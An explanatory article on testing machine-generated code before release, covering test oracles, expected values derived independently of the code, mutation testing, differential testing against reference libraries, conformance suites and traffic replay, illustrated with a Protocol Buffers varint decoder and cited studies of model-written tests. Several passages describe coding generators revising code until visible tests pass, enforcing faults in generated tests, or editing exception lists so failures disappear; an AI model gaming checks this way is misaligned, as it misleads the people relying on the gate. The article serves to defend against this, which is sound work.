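# Independent oracles and layered testing as release gates for machine-generated code

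## What a release gate decides, and why generated code makes it harder

A release gate is a set of checks that code must pass before release. Most software companies run one in some form, usually a server that compiles each proposed change, runs a suite of tests on it, and blocks the change if any test fails. The people who run the gate treat a pass as grounds for shipping, but the strength of those grounds depends on what the checks cover and where the expected results came from.

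Both got harder to establish once AI models started writing the code. The generator is whatever wrote the code under test, either a model or a coding agent, which is a model that can also edit files and run commands. It works from a specification of what the program should do, which may be prose, formal text or just a few examples.

### A program small enough to check by hand

Protocol Buffers is a data format, originally from Google, that programs use to store structured data and send it to one another. It encodes many numbers as varints, or variable-width integers. A varint takes one byte for the number 1 and up to ten for very large numbers, whereas a fixed-width format uses eight bytes for every 64-bit number.

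The format's official description, Protocol Buffers' *Encoding*, gives the rule. The first bit of each byte is a continuation bit: 1 if another byte of the same number follows, 0 if this byte is the last. The other seven bits carry a piece of the number, and the pieces come in little-endian order, which means that the least significant piece comes first. Take the two bytes AC 02, written in hexadecimal:

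1. AC is 1010 1100 in binary. The first bit is 1, so another byte follows.
2. The remaining seven bits, 010 1100, make 32 + 8 + 4 = 44.
3. 02 is 0000 0010. The first bit is 0, so the number ends with this byte, and the remaining bits make 2.
4. The second piece sits seven binary places above the first, so it counts 2⁷ = 128 times over. The number is 44 + 2 × 128 = 300.

In general, if the seven-bit pieces are $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ in the order they arrive, the number is $p_0 + 128\,p_1 + 128^2 p_2 + \dots$ The official description uses a different example, 96 01, which gives 22 + 1 × 128 = 150. For outside confirmation of 300, the readme of Yarn's *varint*, a widely used JavaScript library, shows 300 encoding to AC 02 and AC 02 decoding back to 300.

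A decoder that does this takes perhaps ten lines, and a generator will produce one in seconds, but it is easy to get wrong. A decoder that combines the pieces in the opposite order turns AC 02 into 44 × 128 + 2 = 5634. The official passage on varints also has no explicit rule for some inputs. The input might stop after AC, even though the continuation bit indicates that another byte follows. Ten bytes carry 70 bits of payload, six more than a 64-bit number can hold. And 80 00 decodes to zero, as the single byte 00 does, so a decoder's author has to choose whether to accept the longer encoding.

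### Inputs and oracles

To test the decoder, somebody has to pick an input, such as AC 02, and somebody has to know that the answer should be 300. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) represents a test suite as a finite set of pairs (x, o), where x is an input or a sequence of interactions and o is an oracle. An oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output for a given input is right. The expected value is the correct output for one input according to an oracle, such as 300 for AC 02.

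Testers use the word "oracle" in different ways. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner recalls learning that the expected result was the oracle, and that testers then extended the word to include a reference program that generates expected results. Distinguishing the oracle from the expected result helps because a single wrong oracle can produce thousands of wrong expected results.

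A test reveals little if its input or its oracle is missing or badly chosen. If a tester runs the wrong-order decoder on AC 02 and sees 5634, but has no expected value, the tester learns only that the program ran and printed a number. Even with a perfect oracle, the faulty decoder passes on the input 81 01, because both pieces are 1 and the answer is 1 + 128 = 129 in either order. It also passes on every number from 0 to 127, because each is encoded as a single byte and there are no pieces to put in the wrong order.

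A few lines of code can generate endless random test inputs, but it is harder to know what the program should do with each one. This is the oracle problem. In a classic 1982 statement of it, Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle for it exists, or if working out whether its output is right would take extraordinary effort. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues defined the problem as distinguishing, for a given input, the correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. They noted that researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, and that none of those advances addressed how to check the results.

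Exhaustive testing is impractical even for a program that takes a single 64-bit number. Checking all 2⁶⁴ values at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and the tester would need a trusted answer for each one. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* that, for programs in general, correctness on all inputs is undecidable, a consequence of Rice's theorem. They ask instead how likely a program is to be right on a typical input. A gate therefore relies on a sample of inputs and a fallible source of answers, and either can lead it to a wrong decision.

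### Passing faulty code and blocking correct code

A gate can err by passing faulty code or by blocking correct code. A fault that gets through is called an escape.

Barr and colleagues supply a formal version for the oracle inside the gate. They treat an oracle D as a function that takes a record a of what the tester did and what the program did in response, and returns true (acceptable) or false. The function is partial, meaning that it may return no verdict at all for some records. An oracle that consists of the single entry "AC 02 gives 300" has no verdict on 96 01. They then imagine a ground truth G, an oracle that always gives the right answer, and define two properties:

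- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever it accepts really is right.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is right, it accepts.

An unsound oracle accepts some wrong outputs, and an incomplete one rejects some correct ones. Nobody has access to the ground truth, G, outside trivial cases, and according to Barr and colleagues, test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete.

The oracle and the gate correspond closely, but not symmetrically. A gate with a sound oracle can still pass faulty code, because the test inputs may never expose the fault, as 81 01 never exposes the ordering mistake. Only more or better-chosen inputs can help with that. When a gate blocks correct code, the cause is usually the oracle or a broken test environment, because adding inputs doesn't block correct code as long as the oracle's answers are right.

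The second error gets less attention than the first, but model-written tests produce it regularly. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) examined eight oracles each from the models StarCoder and GPT-4o. Some of StarCoder's correctly failed the buggy version of a program but also failed the fixed version, often because the model had generated more checks than the test called for or had too little context about the code. GPT-4o also tended to overcomplicate its comparisons by checking objects that the test had no reason to compare. The sixteen examples illustrate these mistakes but can't establish how often they occur.

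A gate that blocks everything has no escapes, and a gate with no checks never blocks correct code, so the escape rate and the false-block rate each mean little without the other. False blocks can also turn into escapes. An engineer who encounters a wrong test can question it or delete it, but a generator told to make every test pass may instead change a correct decoder until it returns the wrong number that the test requires.

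### Three layers

The gates discussed here combine three kinds of check. The first compares the program's outputs with expected values computed independently of the code. The second is compatibility testing, which checks that the new code behaves as required by a reference implementation, a published standard or existing users. The third is malformed-input testing, which feeds the program invalid, truncated, oversized or hostile input and checks that it fails safely.

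The layers differ mostly in where their oracles come from, and researchers have studied those sources unevenly. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles that people specify formally, 245 with oracles derived from other artefacts, such as an earlier version of the system, and 76 with implicit oracles, which need no description of the particular program because a crash is wrong in almost any program. The remaining 56 were about coping without an automated oracle. The three layers match these categories only roughly, but the comparison explains why malformed-input tests are so easy to run in bulk. It also explains why they miss bugs like the wrong-order decoder, which promptly returns 5634 without crashing or reporting an error.

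### What changes when a model writes the code

The most visible change is the volume of code. Some of the most striking figures are self-reported by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic reported in its stock-market prospectus that Claude accounted for more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The prospectus doesn't define "contribution", and Anthropic acknowledges in it that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. In an earlier publication, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also cautioned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so growth in them almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For a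 release gate, however, quantity is the relevant measure, because a person or a tool has to check every line regardless of its value.

Human review, the traditional last check before release, hasn't kept up even with far smaller increases. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who found that developers using AI produced 30% more code, with no statistically significant rise in finished software. Average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Reviews are also less thorough. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe, reported by Inc. Russia, 82% said staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said they understand only the general idea of the program, and 11% mainly check that the code runs and passes its automated tests, so their review relies mostly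 on those tests.

One response is to have a model review the code, and 47% of those surveyed said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change. It estimates in retrospect that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, which makes the review useful but leaves most of those bugs undetected.

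The volume of generated code is itself a reason to rely more on automated tests, but the generator often writes those too. Sion and April describe the typical arrangement, in which one agent implements the specification, writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures, edits the code and reports that the change is ready. Software engineers have long distrusted this when people do it. Testing handbooks advise programmers against testing their own programs, and standards for critical software require verification by people with some independence from the developers. For generators, there is direct evidence of harm. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests a model writes after seeing faulty code catch fewer of the faults (14% against 25%). The generator can also run the visible tests and revise its code until they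 pass, which makes passing them weaker evidence than passing tests it had no access to.

### What would justify releasing the decoder?

Suppose a generator returns a varint decoder together with twenty tests, and all twenty pass. As bshastry (2026) points out in *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess*, this shows only that the program and its oracle agree. If the generator misread the order of the 7-bit groups, its test file may well wrongly list 5634 as the expected value for AC 02, and two hundred more tests from the same source would also pass.

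A reviewer with ten minutes could do better by using the official rule to decode AC 02 by hand. The answer is 300, and comparing it with the decoder's output exposes the ordering mistake. Running the decoder and an established library on the same few million byte strings and comparing the results would turn up rarer mistakes, such as one that affects only numbers longer than five bytes. Feeding the decoder a lone AC, or eleven bytes that all have the continuation bit set, would show whether it stops cleanly or reads past the end of its input.

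Sion and April ask the general question of what independent evidence is enough for a human to authorise a release. Independence is the demanding requirement. The pencil calculation counts as evidence because the person doing it never looked at the decoder. It would count for much less if that person had taken the rule from the generator's comments in the code.

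## Expected values computed independently of the code

An independent oracle's errors come from a different source than the errors in the code it checks. In practice, independence is a matter of degree. Someone who decodes AC 02 with a pencil can't repeat a typing mistake in the decoder, but if the hand calculation and the generated code both rest on the same misreading of "little-endian", both will produce 5634. So for any source of expected values, a tester needs to know which mistakes it could share with the code.

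### Sources of expected values

Hand calculation is slow but easy to audit. The working for AC 02 takes four lines, and a reviewer can check each one against the official rule. The calculation doesn't depend on the decoder's code, programming language or arithmetic. It does depend on the same specification, so a gap or an error there affects both the expected value and the decoder. People also make mistakes, especially on ten-byte inputs. Nobody will work out thousands of values this way, so the tester shouldn't spend effort on uninformative inputs like 81 01.

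A published test vector is an input that comes with its correct output, usually from the body that maintains the standard. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes large sets of them for cryptographic algorithms. For varints, the worked example in the official description can serve as a test vector. The bytes 96 01 must decode to 150, but the wrong-order decoder returns 22 × 128 + 1 = 2817. Published vectors are independent of both the generator and the tester. But they are public, so the generator may well have been trained on them, and a program with those few answers hard-coded would pass. The people who write the vectors often wrote the specification too, so a misconception of theirs can appear in both.

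A second program can generate millions of expected values. It won't repeat the first program's typing errors, but its author worked from the same specification and may have misread the same sentence. If one model wrote both programs, both are also subject to the errors that model tends to make. An established library is usually a better choice than a new program because years of use have exposed many of its faults.

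An executable specification is a second program whose author gives up speed and features so that a reader can compare it with the prose rule. For varints, one formula is enough. If the bytes are $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{value} = \sum_i (b_i \bmod 128) \times 128^i$$

A production decoder also has to read from a stream, stop at the right byte and guard against overflow, and it may have a shortcut for one-byte numbers. The formula does none of this, so it can't go wrong in the same places. But it still depends on how its author read the rule. An author who believes that the most significant piece comes first will put the exponents in the wrong order in the formula too. The formula also has the same gaps as the specification. For example, given only the byte AC, it returns 44 without reporting an error.

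### Rules that work without a known answer

A partial oracle can reject some wrong outputs without having the right one to compare them with. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, mention the example of a sorting function, whose output must contain exactly the same items as its input. A tester can check this without sorting the list. A function that returns the list unchanged also passes, so the tester needs a second rule, that no item is smaller than the one before it. Together, the two rules determine the correct output for sorting, but most programs have no set of simple rules that does this.

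The best-known test for a decoder is the round trip, which encodes a number, decodes the result, and checks that the original number comes back. A script can try this on millions of random numbers. But suppose the generator wrote both the encoder and the decoder, and both put the most significant 7-bit group first, whereas Protocol Buffers puts it last. The mistake is plausible, because MIDI files store numbers that way. The encoder turns 300 into 82 2C, the decoder turns 82 2C into 2 × 128 + 44 = 300, and the round trip succeeds for every number, even though neither program can exchange data with other Protocol Buffers software. If the test uses a correct encoder written by someone else, 300 becomes AC 02, the faulty decoder returns 5634, and the test fails.

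A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for related inputs. For example, if a varint is short enough to have room for another byte, setting the continuation bit of its last byte and appending 00 should not change the number, because the added byte contributes zero. AC 02 becomes AC 82 00, and both mean 300. The wrong-order decoder returns 5634 for the first and 44 × 128² + 2 × 128 = 721,152 for the second, so the tester can detect the error without knowing that the correct value is 300. The relation applies only if the decoder accepts padded encodings, which the official passage on varints leaves open.

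This relation also misses some faults. A decoder that returns 0 for every input satisfies it, although it fails the round trip. The relation also depends on the tester's reading of the specification. A tester who assumed the opposite byte order would pad at the front, with 80 AC 02, and the faulty decoder would pass by returning 5634 both times.

### Values derived before or after the code

The simplest way to keep the code from influencing an expected value is to derive the value before the code exists. Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much this matters when a model writes the tests. They used three public benchmarks of Python tasks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, in which each task has a description, a reference solution and a set of tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions per task. From the solutions that returned wrong answers, the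 researchers discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then kept the one per task that failed the fewest. This gave them a set of real model mistakes that were fairly hard to catch.

The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The 14% detection rate mentioned earlier is for tests requested in the same conversation as the faulty code, as would happen with a coding assistant. The 25% rate is for tests written in a fresh conversation, where the model saw only the task description.

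The reason appears to be that once a model has an implementation, it writes down what the implementation does, even when it also has the correct description. When the models had the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. Removing the code and keeping the description improved detection by 13.2 points.

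Better prompting didn't fix this. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, to summarise the code first, or to question and revise their own tests, fault detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. Writing more tests didn't fix it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests with the self-questioning method and 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set caught more faults. For the MBPP tasks, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions were still better than tests written from the original descriptions and the code.

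Still, tests whose author had never seen the code caught only 25% of the faults. This is partly because the researchers selected difficult faults. Another reason may be that a fresh conversation removes only one shared influence. The same model still reads the same description both times and can misread it in the same way. The researchers did not have a different model or a person write the tests, so the experiment can't show how much further independence would help. The tasks were also small functions, much smaller than an industrial system.

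*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* reports a result that seems to point the other way, since seeing faulty code helped the models. In its experiment with 36 real Java bugs, the models had to supply the missing assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result. They got 40.7% right with only the rest of the test to go on, and 53.6% with the whole surrounding class, taken from the buggy version.

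Most of that gain, however, seems to come from more tests compiling, as the compilation rate rose from 49.4% to 76.3%. If non-compiling tests count as failures, as the figures imply, about 83% of the compiling tests were correct without the class and about 70% with it. The class was also the models' only source of information about what the program should do, and comments in source code often contain some specification. In one bug, from the HTML library jsoup, the comment above the faulty function specifies a "deep copy", meaning a fully separate one, but the code lets the copy share data with the original. A test author given the function names, types and comments, but not the function bodies, would have most of the useful information and less of the misleading information.

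A small pilot on ten real bugs in a Java library also gives some support for writing oracles from requirements. Five models wrote oracles from plain-language business requirements, without source code or example outputs, and the oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. Accuracy varied widely across bugs and models. The researchers had written each requirement by hand from the known fix, which probably made it more specific than requirements usually are.

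### Snapshot tests

A snapshot test takes its expected value from the code. The developer runs the program and saves its output, and the test compares later runs with that output. If the program has the wrong-order decoder when the output is saved, the expected value for AC 02 is 5634, and the test passes until someone fixes the decoder.

Snapshots are useful when, for example, someone rewrites a decoder to make it faster and needs to check with little effort whether any output has changed. They provide no evidence that the original output was right.

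Generated tests often work like snapshots without the name. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens when a project accepts them unchecked. They took 145 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Into the changed code they planted small faults, and kept those that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, with up to six turns to make the test pass and cover the changed lines. It never saw the correct version. The researchers ran every test on both versions and sorted the results:

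| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise an error.

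There were 3.5 to 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. Most test-generating tools contribute to this imbalance by keeping a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault must fail on that code, so these tools repair or discard it. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because the researchers also kept tests that were still failing when the turns ran out.

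Charoosaei and colleagues also carried each fault and its enforcing test forward through as many as 49 later pull requests, after which 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault present. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault, and only 7 of 2,480 tests began to detect it. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

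The planted faults were simpler than many real ones, and a stronger model might detect more of them. But it would be subject to the same acceptance rule, and if it followed instructions more faithfully, it might enforce faults more reliably. The researchers advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the description of the change, not against the current code's output.

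### Records, tolerances and freezing

Each expected value should have a note of its origin. For the decoder, a note might record that AC 02 gives 300 and that a named person worked this out by hand from the official varint rule before the decoder existed. When a test fails months later, somebody has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and without the note they may have only the code to judge by. The notes should also cover decisions that the specification leaves open. If the team chooses to accept 80 00 as zero, the note should name the team as the source so that nobody later mistakes the choice for a requirement.

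Integers either match or they don't. For programs that compute with fractions, two correct methods can differ in the last few digits, so a test accepts an output $y$ when it lies close enough to the expected value $v$:

$$|y - v| \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is part of the oracle and can also be wrong. *QTestBench* (Terki, Innan and colleagues, 2026) examined generated tests for quantum programs, including tests for a task that asks for a small circuit whose result is a number. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with a tolerance of 0.0001, which the researchers had requested in their prompt. The test rejected a human reference solution that the task's official checker accepts, because the solution's result differed from the expected value by slightly more than the tolerance. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a purely structural test for the same task. This test confirmed that the required functions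 existed but never ran them on the official inputs, so it passed solutions that returned wrong numbers.

A defensible tolerance comes from the specification or from an analysis of how much rounding error the calculation can accumulate. Testers should set it before anyone sees the new program's output. A tester who widens it until the test passes is fitting the tolerance to the program's error.

Once the values and tolerances are settled, the team freezes them so that the generator cannot edit them. If a value turns out to be wrong, a person goes back to the specification, corrects the value and records the reason. A different result from the code may be a good reason to check an expected value, but it is not a reason to change it.

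### Planting faults to test the tests

A frozen set of expected values can be entirely correct and still test very little. Mutation testing checks for this by planting known faults in a program, one at a time, to see whether the tests notice. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and a test that gives a different outcome on the mutant than on the original kills it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, define the mutation score as

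$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{killed} + \text{surviving}}$$

Here are four mutants of a correct varint decoder that adds its pieces together, with the output of each for three inputs:

| Decoder | 81 01 | AC 02 | 80 80 80 80 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 129 | 300 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Pieces in the opposite order | 129 | 5634 | 16 |
| Place value grows by 256 per piece, not 128 | 257 | 556 | 68,719,476,736 |
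| Continuation bit left in the number | 257 | 428 | 4,565,516,416 |
| Only the lowest 32 bits kept | 129 | 300 | 0 |

A suite with only the first two inputs kills three of the four mutants, a score of 75%. To kill the fourth, the suite needs a test with a number of at least 2³². The third input supplies one that is easy to work out by hand, because its pieces are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 16, and 16 × 128⁴ = 2³². Adding this input raises the score to 100%.

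A fifth mutant might join the pieces with a bitwise OR instead of addition. The pieces never overlap, so both operations always give the same result and no test can kill the mutant. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant, so testers examine the survivors or accept an approximation.

The score measures how sensitive a suite is, but a sensitive suite can be wrong. If a snapshot of the wrong-order decoder records 5634, any mutant of that decoder that returns a different number for AC 02 fails the snapshot, so a large enough file of wrong answers could score 100%. Terki and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a mutant only if the benchmark's official checker confirms that it is wrong, and by also measuring how many correct solutions a suite accepts. Their quality score multiplies the share of correct solutions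 accepted by the share of wrong ones rejected, and is zero if the suite doesn't run. Nearly all the generated suites ran, but the best model scored only 0.71 on one set of quantum tasks and 0.34 on the other.

Planted faults may also differ from the ones generators make. Hamidi and colleagues collected 6,066 faulty programs from five models, each the hardest to catch for its task. They repeatedly drew small suites from a pool of generated tests, matching the whole pool on one of three measures: the share of statements executed, the share of branches taken (both outcomes of each decision), or the mutation score. They distinguished triggering a fault, where the input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, from detecting it, where the test also has an expected value that exposes the difference.

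On average, the suites triggered 32.9% of the faults when chosen by statement coverage, 38.9% by branch coverage and 32.2% by mutation score, but in all three cases they detected only about 1% to 2%. So the tests had inputs that would have revealed roughly a third of the faults, but their oracles missed nearly all of these. These detection rates are much lower than the 14% and 25% in the earlier experiment, probably in part because the selected faults were harder to detect and the suites were reduced.

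The researchers then hid the code and had models write new expected values from the task descriptions. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. Only the suites chosen by mutation score improved, which is odd because better expected values should help the other suites too. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the improvement.

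A surviving mutant is solid evidence of a gap in the decoder's tests, but a score of 100% is weak evidence that there are no gaps, because the four mutants in the table are only mistakes that somebody thought of.

### Wrong expected values

Deriving expected values independently keeps the code's mistakes out of the tests, but the person or model deriving them can make new ones. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano write complete tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, then examined each incorrect test by hand. On the six benchmarks with full figures, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. A reviewer's time is therefore best spent checking the expected outputs.

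Their own system, Nexus, tries to repair such errors. Four model-based reviewers with different instructions discuss each proposed value. A model then writes a plausible version of the program, and the system runs the proposed values against it and revises those that fail. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, this raised the share of correct values from 46.3% for the best earlier method to 57.7% with GPT-4.1-mini, which still left more than four in ten wrong. The model writes the trial program from the documentation, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of that program as a source of truth independent of the documentation. If the model misreads the order of the varint pieces, the system will flag the correct value, 300, as an error and may change it to 5634.

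Tests written by people can also be wrong, even when the people writing them never saw the code being tested. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives a coding model a real issue from an open-source project and judges its solution with the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited problems that models often failed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution does not need. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, because the audit focused on problems with frequent failures, but the 82 flawed problems alone would make up 16% of the benchmark.

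In one example, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a helper function called get_annotation, so a solution that does the same work under another name fails before any test runs. In another, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three issues in one function. The task describes only the third, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

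These tests were independent of the models' code, but they depended heavily on another program, the developers' fix. They are incomplete in the formal sense, so a gate that used them would block correct code. A generator told to make them pass would have to guess names and requirements missing from its specification.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the problem to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left some too strict and others vague or misleading. The developers wrote those tests to protect a particular fix in a particular codebase, not to judge every other correct solution.

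## Compatibility tests against existing systems

Compatibility tests often take their expected values from a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour the team treats as the standard for the new one. For the varint decoder, that could be an established library. The library can supply millions of expected values, but where it has bugs, those values may be wrong.

Much of the recent evidence comes from ports, in which a generator translates a working program into another language and the old program serves as the reference. Danjou argues in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* that a port is safer than a rewrite from scratch. An old program contains years of fixes for odd cases that customers ran into, and he argues that a port keeps these fixes because they are captured in the program's behaviour and tests. But a generator can lose a fix in translation, and the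 team will find out before release only if it checks for that case.

### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a published set of compatibility tests for a standard or protocol. For a data format, it looks much like a set of test vectors. A small suite for varints might require a decoder to return 150 for the bytes 96 01, 300 for AC 02, and an error for AC alone. For a network protocol, the program under test needs something to exchange messages with, so the suite supplies a client to test a new server, or a server to test a new client, and checks each message the program sends back.

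Connect, a system from the company Buf that lets programs call one another's functions over a network, has a suite like this. Buf reports that connect-rust, a Rust implementation, passes all 3,600 server tests and all 6,872 client tests across three protocols.

Two correct servers rarely send identical bytes. One may list its headers in a different order or word an error message differently. A compatibility suite therefore has to normalise the outputs, which means removing differences that don't matter before comparing the rest. For example, it might compare the error code and ignore the text beside it. Anyone who uses the suite also adopts these choices about what to ignore.

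When a test fails, the tester looks up the rule in the standard the test is meant to enforce. Usually the new code breaks the rule. Sometimes the suite is stricter than the standard, in which case the team can list the test as a known exception and record why. The generator should not be able to edit that list, because it could then list any failing test as an exception.

A full pass shows that the program met the tested requirements on the tested inputs. It doesn't cover the rest of the standard, and connect-rust passed its suite while it still had security faults. The suite is also public, so a generator can run it any number of times during development.

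When a widely used program has no complete standard, developers can use its own tests to check whether other software is compatible with it. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is designed to behave like the older and more widely used Node.js. According to release notes quoted by Willison, Bun 1.4 added 1,517 tests from the Node.js suite. Such tests can capture undocumented behaviour, but they can also require incidental details of the original program, as the developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

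### Differential testing

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and examining every difference in their outputs. William McKeeman of Digital Equipment Corporation named the method in a 1998 paper on testing C compilers. He generated C programs at random, gave them to several compilers, and treated any disagreement, crash or endless loop as a possible bug. Two correct compilers may disagree because the C standard leaves the result of some programs undefined.

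For the varint decoder, the procedure is:

1. Generate a byte string.
2. Run the new decoder and the reference library on it.
3. Normalise both results, for example by converting both numbers to decimal text and every kind of error to the word "rejected".
4. If the normalised results differ, save the input.
5. Shorten the saved input for as long as the difference remains, so that whoever investigates has less to read.
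6. Work out which program is wrong, if either is.

If $P$ is the new program, $R$ the reference, $N$ the normalisation and $T$ the set of inputs tried, a pass means that

$$N(P(x)) = N(R(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in T$$

Both $N$ and $T$ can hide faults. If the normalisation reduces every error to "rejected", the test can't detect that the new decoder reports an oversized number as a truncated one. That may be harmless, or it may break a program that waits for more data whenever it receives the truncation error.

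The choice of inputs has less obvious effects on which cases get tested. If the tester draws every byte at random, each continuation bit is set half the time, so one string in 32 has a varint that runs past five bytes. A few million strings will include plenty of those. If the tester instead encodes random 64-bit numbers, half of them need ten bytes and nearly all the rest need nine. Numbers below 128 will practically never appear, although they are probably the most common in real data. An ordinary encoder also never produces a padded input like 80 00 or a truncated one like AC. McKeeman dealt with a similar problem by generating inputs at several levels of quality, from random characters to fully valid programs, because a compiler rejects random characters before most of its code has run.

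The table shows four differences that a team might find, one after another, while fixing a new decoder. The reference is a JavaScript library that returns ordinary JavaScript numbers, which represent integers exactly only up to 2⁵³.

| Input | New decoder | Reference | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC 02 | 5634 | 300 | The new decoder reverses the pieces | Fix the new decoder |
| AC | "unexpected end" | "truncated input" | The messages differ, the behaviour doesn't | Adjust the normalisation |
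| 80 00 | rejected | 0 | The official passage has no explicit rule | Find out whether existing users send padded numbers |
| 81 80 80 80 80 80 80 10 | 9,007,199,254,740,993 | 9,007,199,254,740,992 | The reference rounds the number | Keep the new result and record the exception |

In the last row, the new decoder is right, and an agent told to remove every difference would make it wrong. If the generator had translated the library faithfully, including its rounding, the test would have found no difference. A pass shows that the new code matches the reference on the inputs tried, even where the reference is wrong. Sometimes a team wants to keep the reference's bugs because users have built software around the old behaviour, but the team should know that it is choosing compatibility over correctness.

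Triage is much easier when the two programs differ by one known change. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment that used such pairs to check whether a model had found a bug. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, nine of them from the database SQLite, and gave a model the source code from before each repair. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input made the repaired and unrepaired versions return different values or produce different output.

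The results depended heavily on where the inputs came from. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the code and worked out inputs from what it read, but none with fuzzing, which automatically generates very many inputs. When the researchers also told the model which rule each program was supposed to obey, it found 20 bugs with code review and one with fuzzing. Some newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code, so memory may have inflated the code-review results. Still, every trial used the same comparison, which could reveal a bug only when an input made the two versions behave differently.

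### Replaying real traffic

Traffic replay tests the new system with requests from actual use, whereas generated inputs reflect the tester's guesses about what matters. A team can record requests and send them to both systems later, or copy live requests as they arrive. With live traffic, the old system continues to answer users, and the new system's answers go only to the comparison. Scientist, a library GitHub described in 2016, does this by running old and new code for the same call, returning the old result and recording any mismatch.

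Duplicating a request can do harm, such as charging a credit card twice. To prevent this, the team has to replace the charging step in the new system with a stand-in, so the comparison no longer tests the real step. A recorded request for an account balance will give a different answer if the account has changed by the time the team replays it, so the team needs to save the relevant data along with the request.

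Normalisation removes legitimate differences between two runs, such as those in timestamps and random request identifiers. Triage then usually starts by grouping the remaining differences, because one missing field can make thousands of responses differ. Fixing the largest group first raises the match rate fastest, but the most harmful fault may affect only a handful of requests.

A high match rate shows that the new system would have given most of the recorded users the same answers during the recording period. The test covers common behaviour well, including undocumented quirks, but a recording from June won't include requests that customers send only at the end of the tax year.

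### The Messages API

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, send requests to the Claude models through the Messages API. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (25 November 2026) describes how the company ported it from Python. Traffic had grown roughly 1,800-fold since early 2024, and Rust needs far less processor time per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), getting it ready for customers took months.

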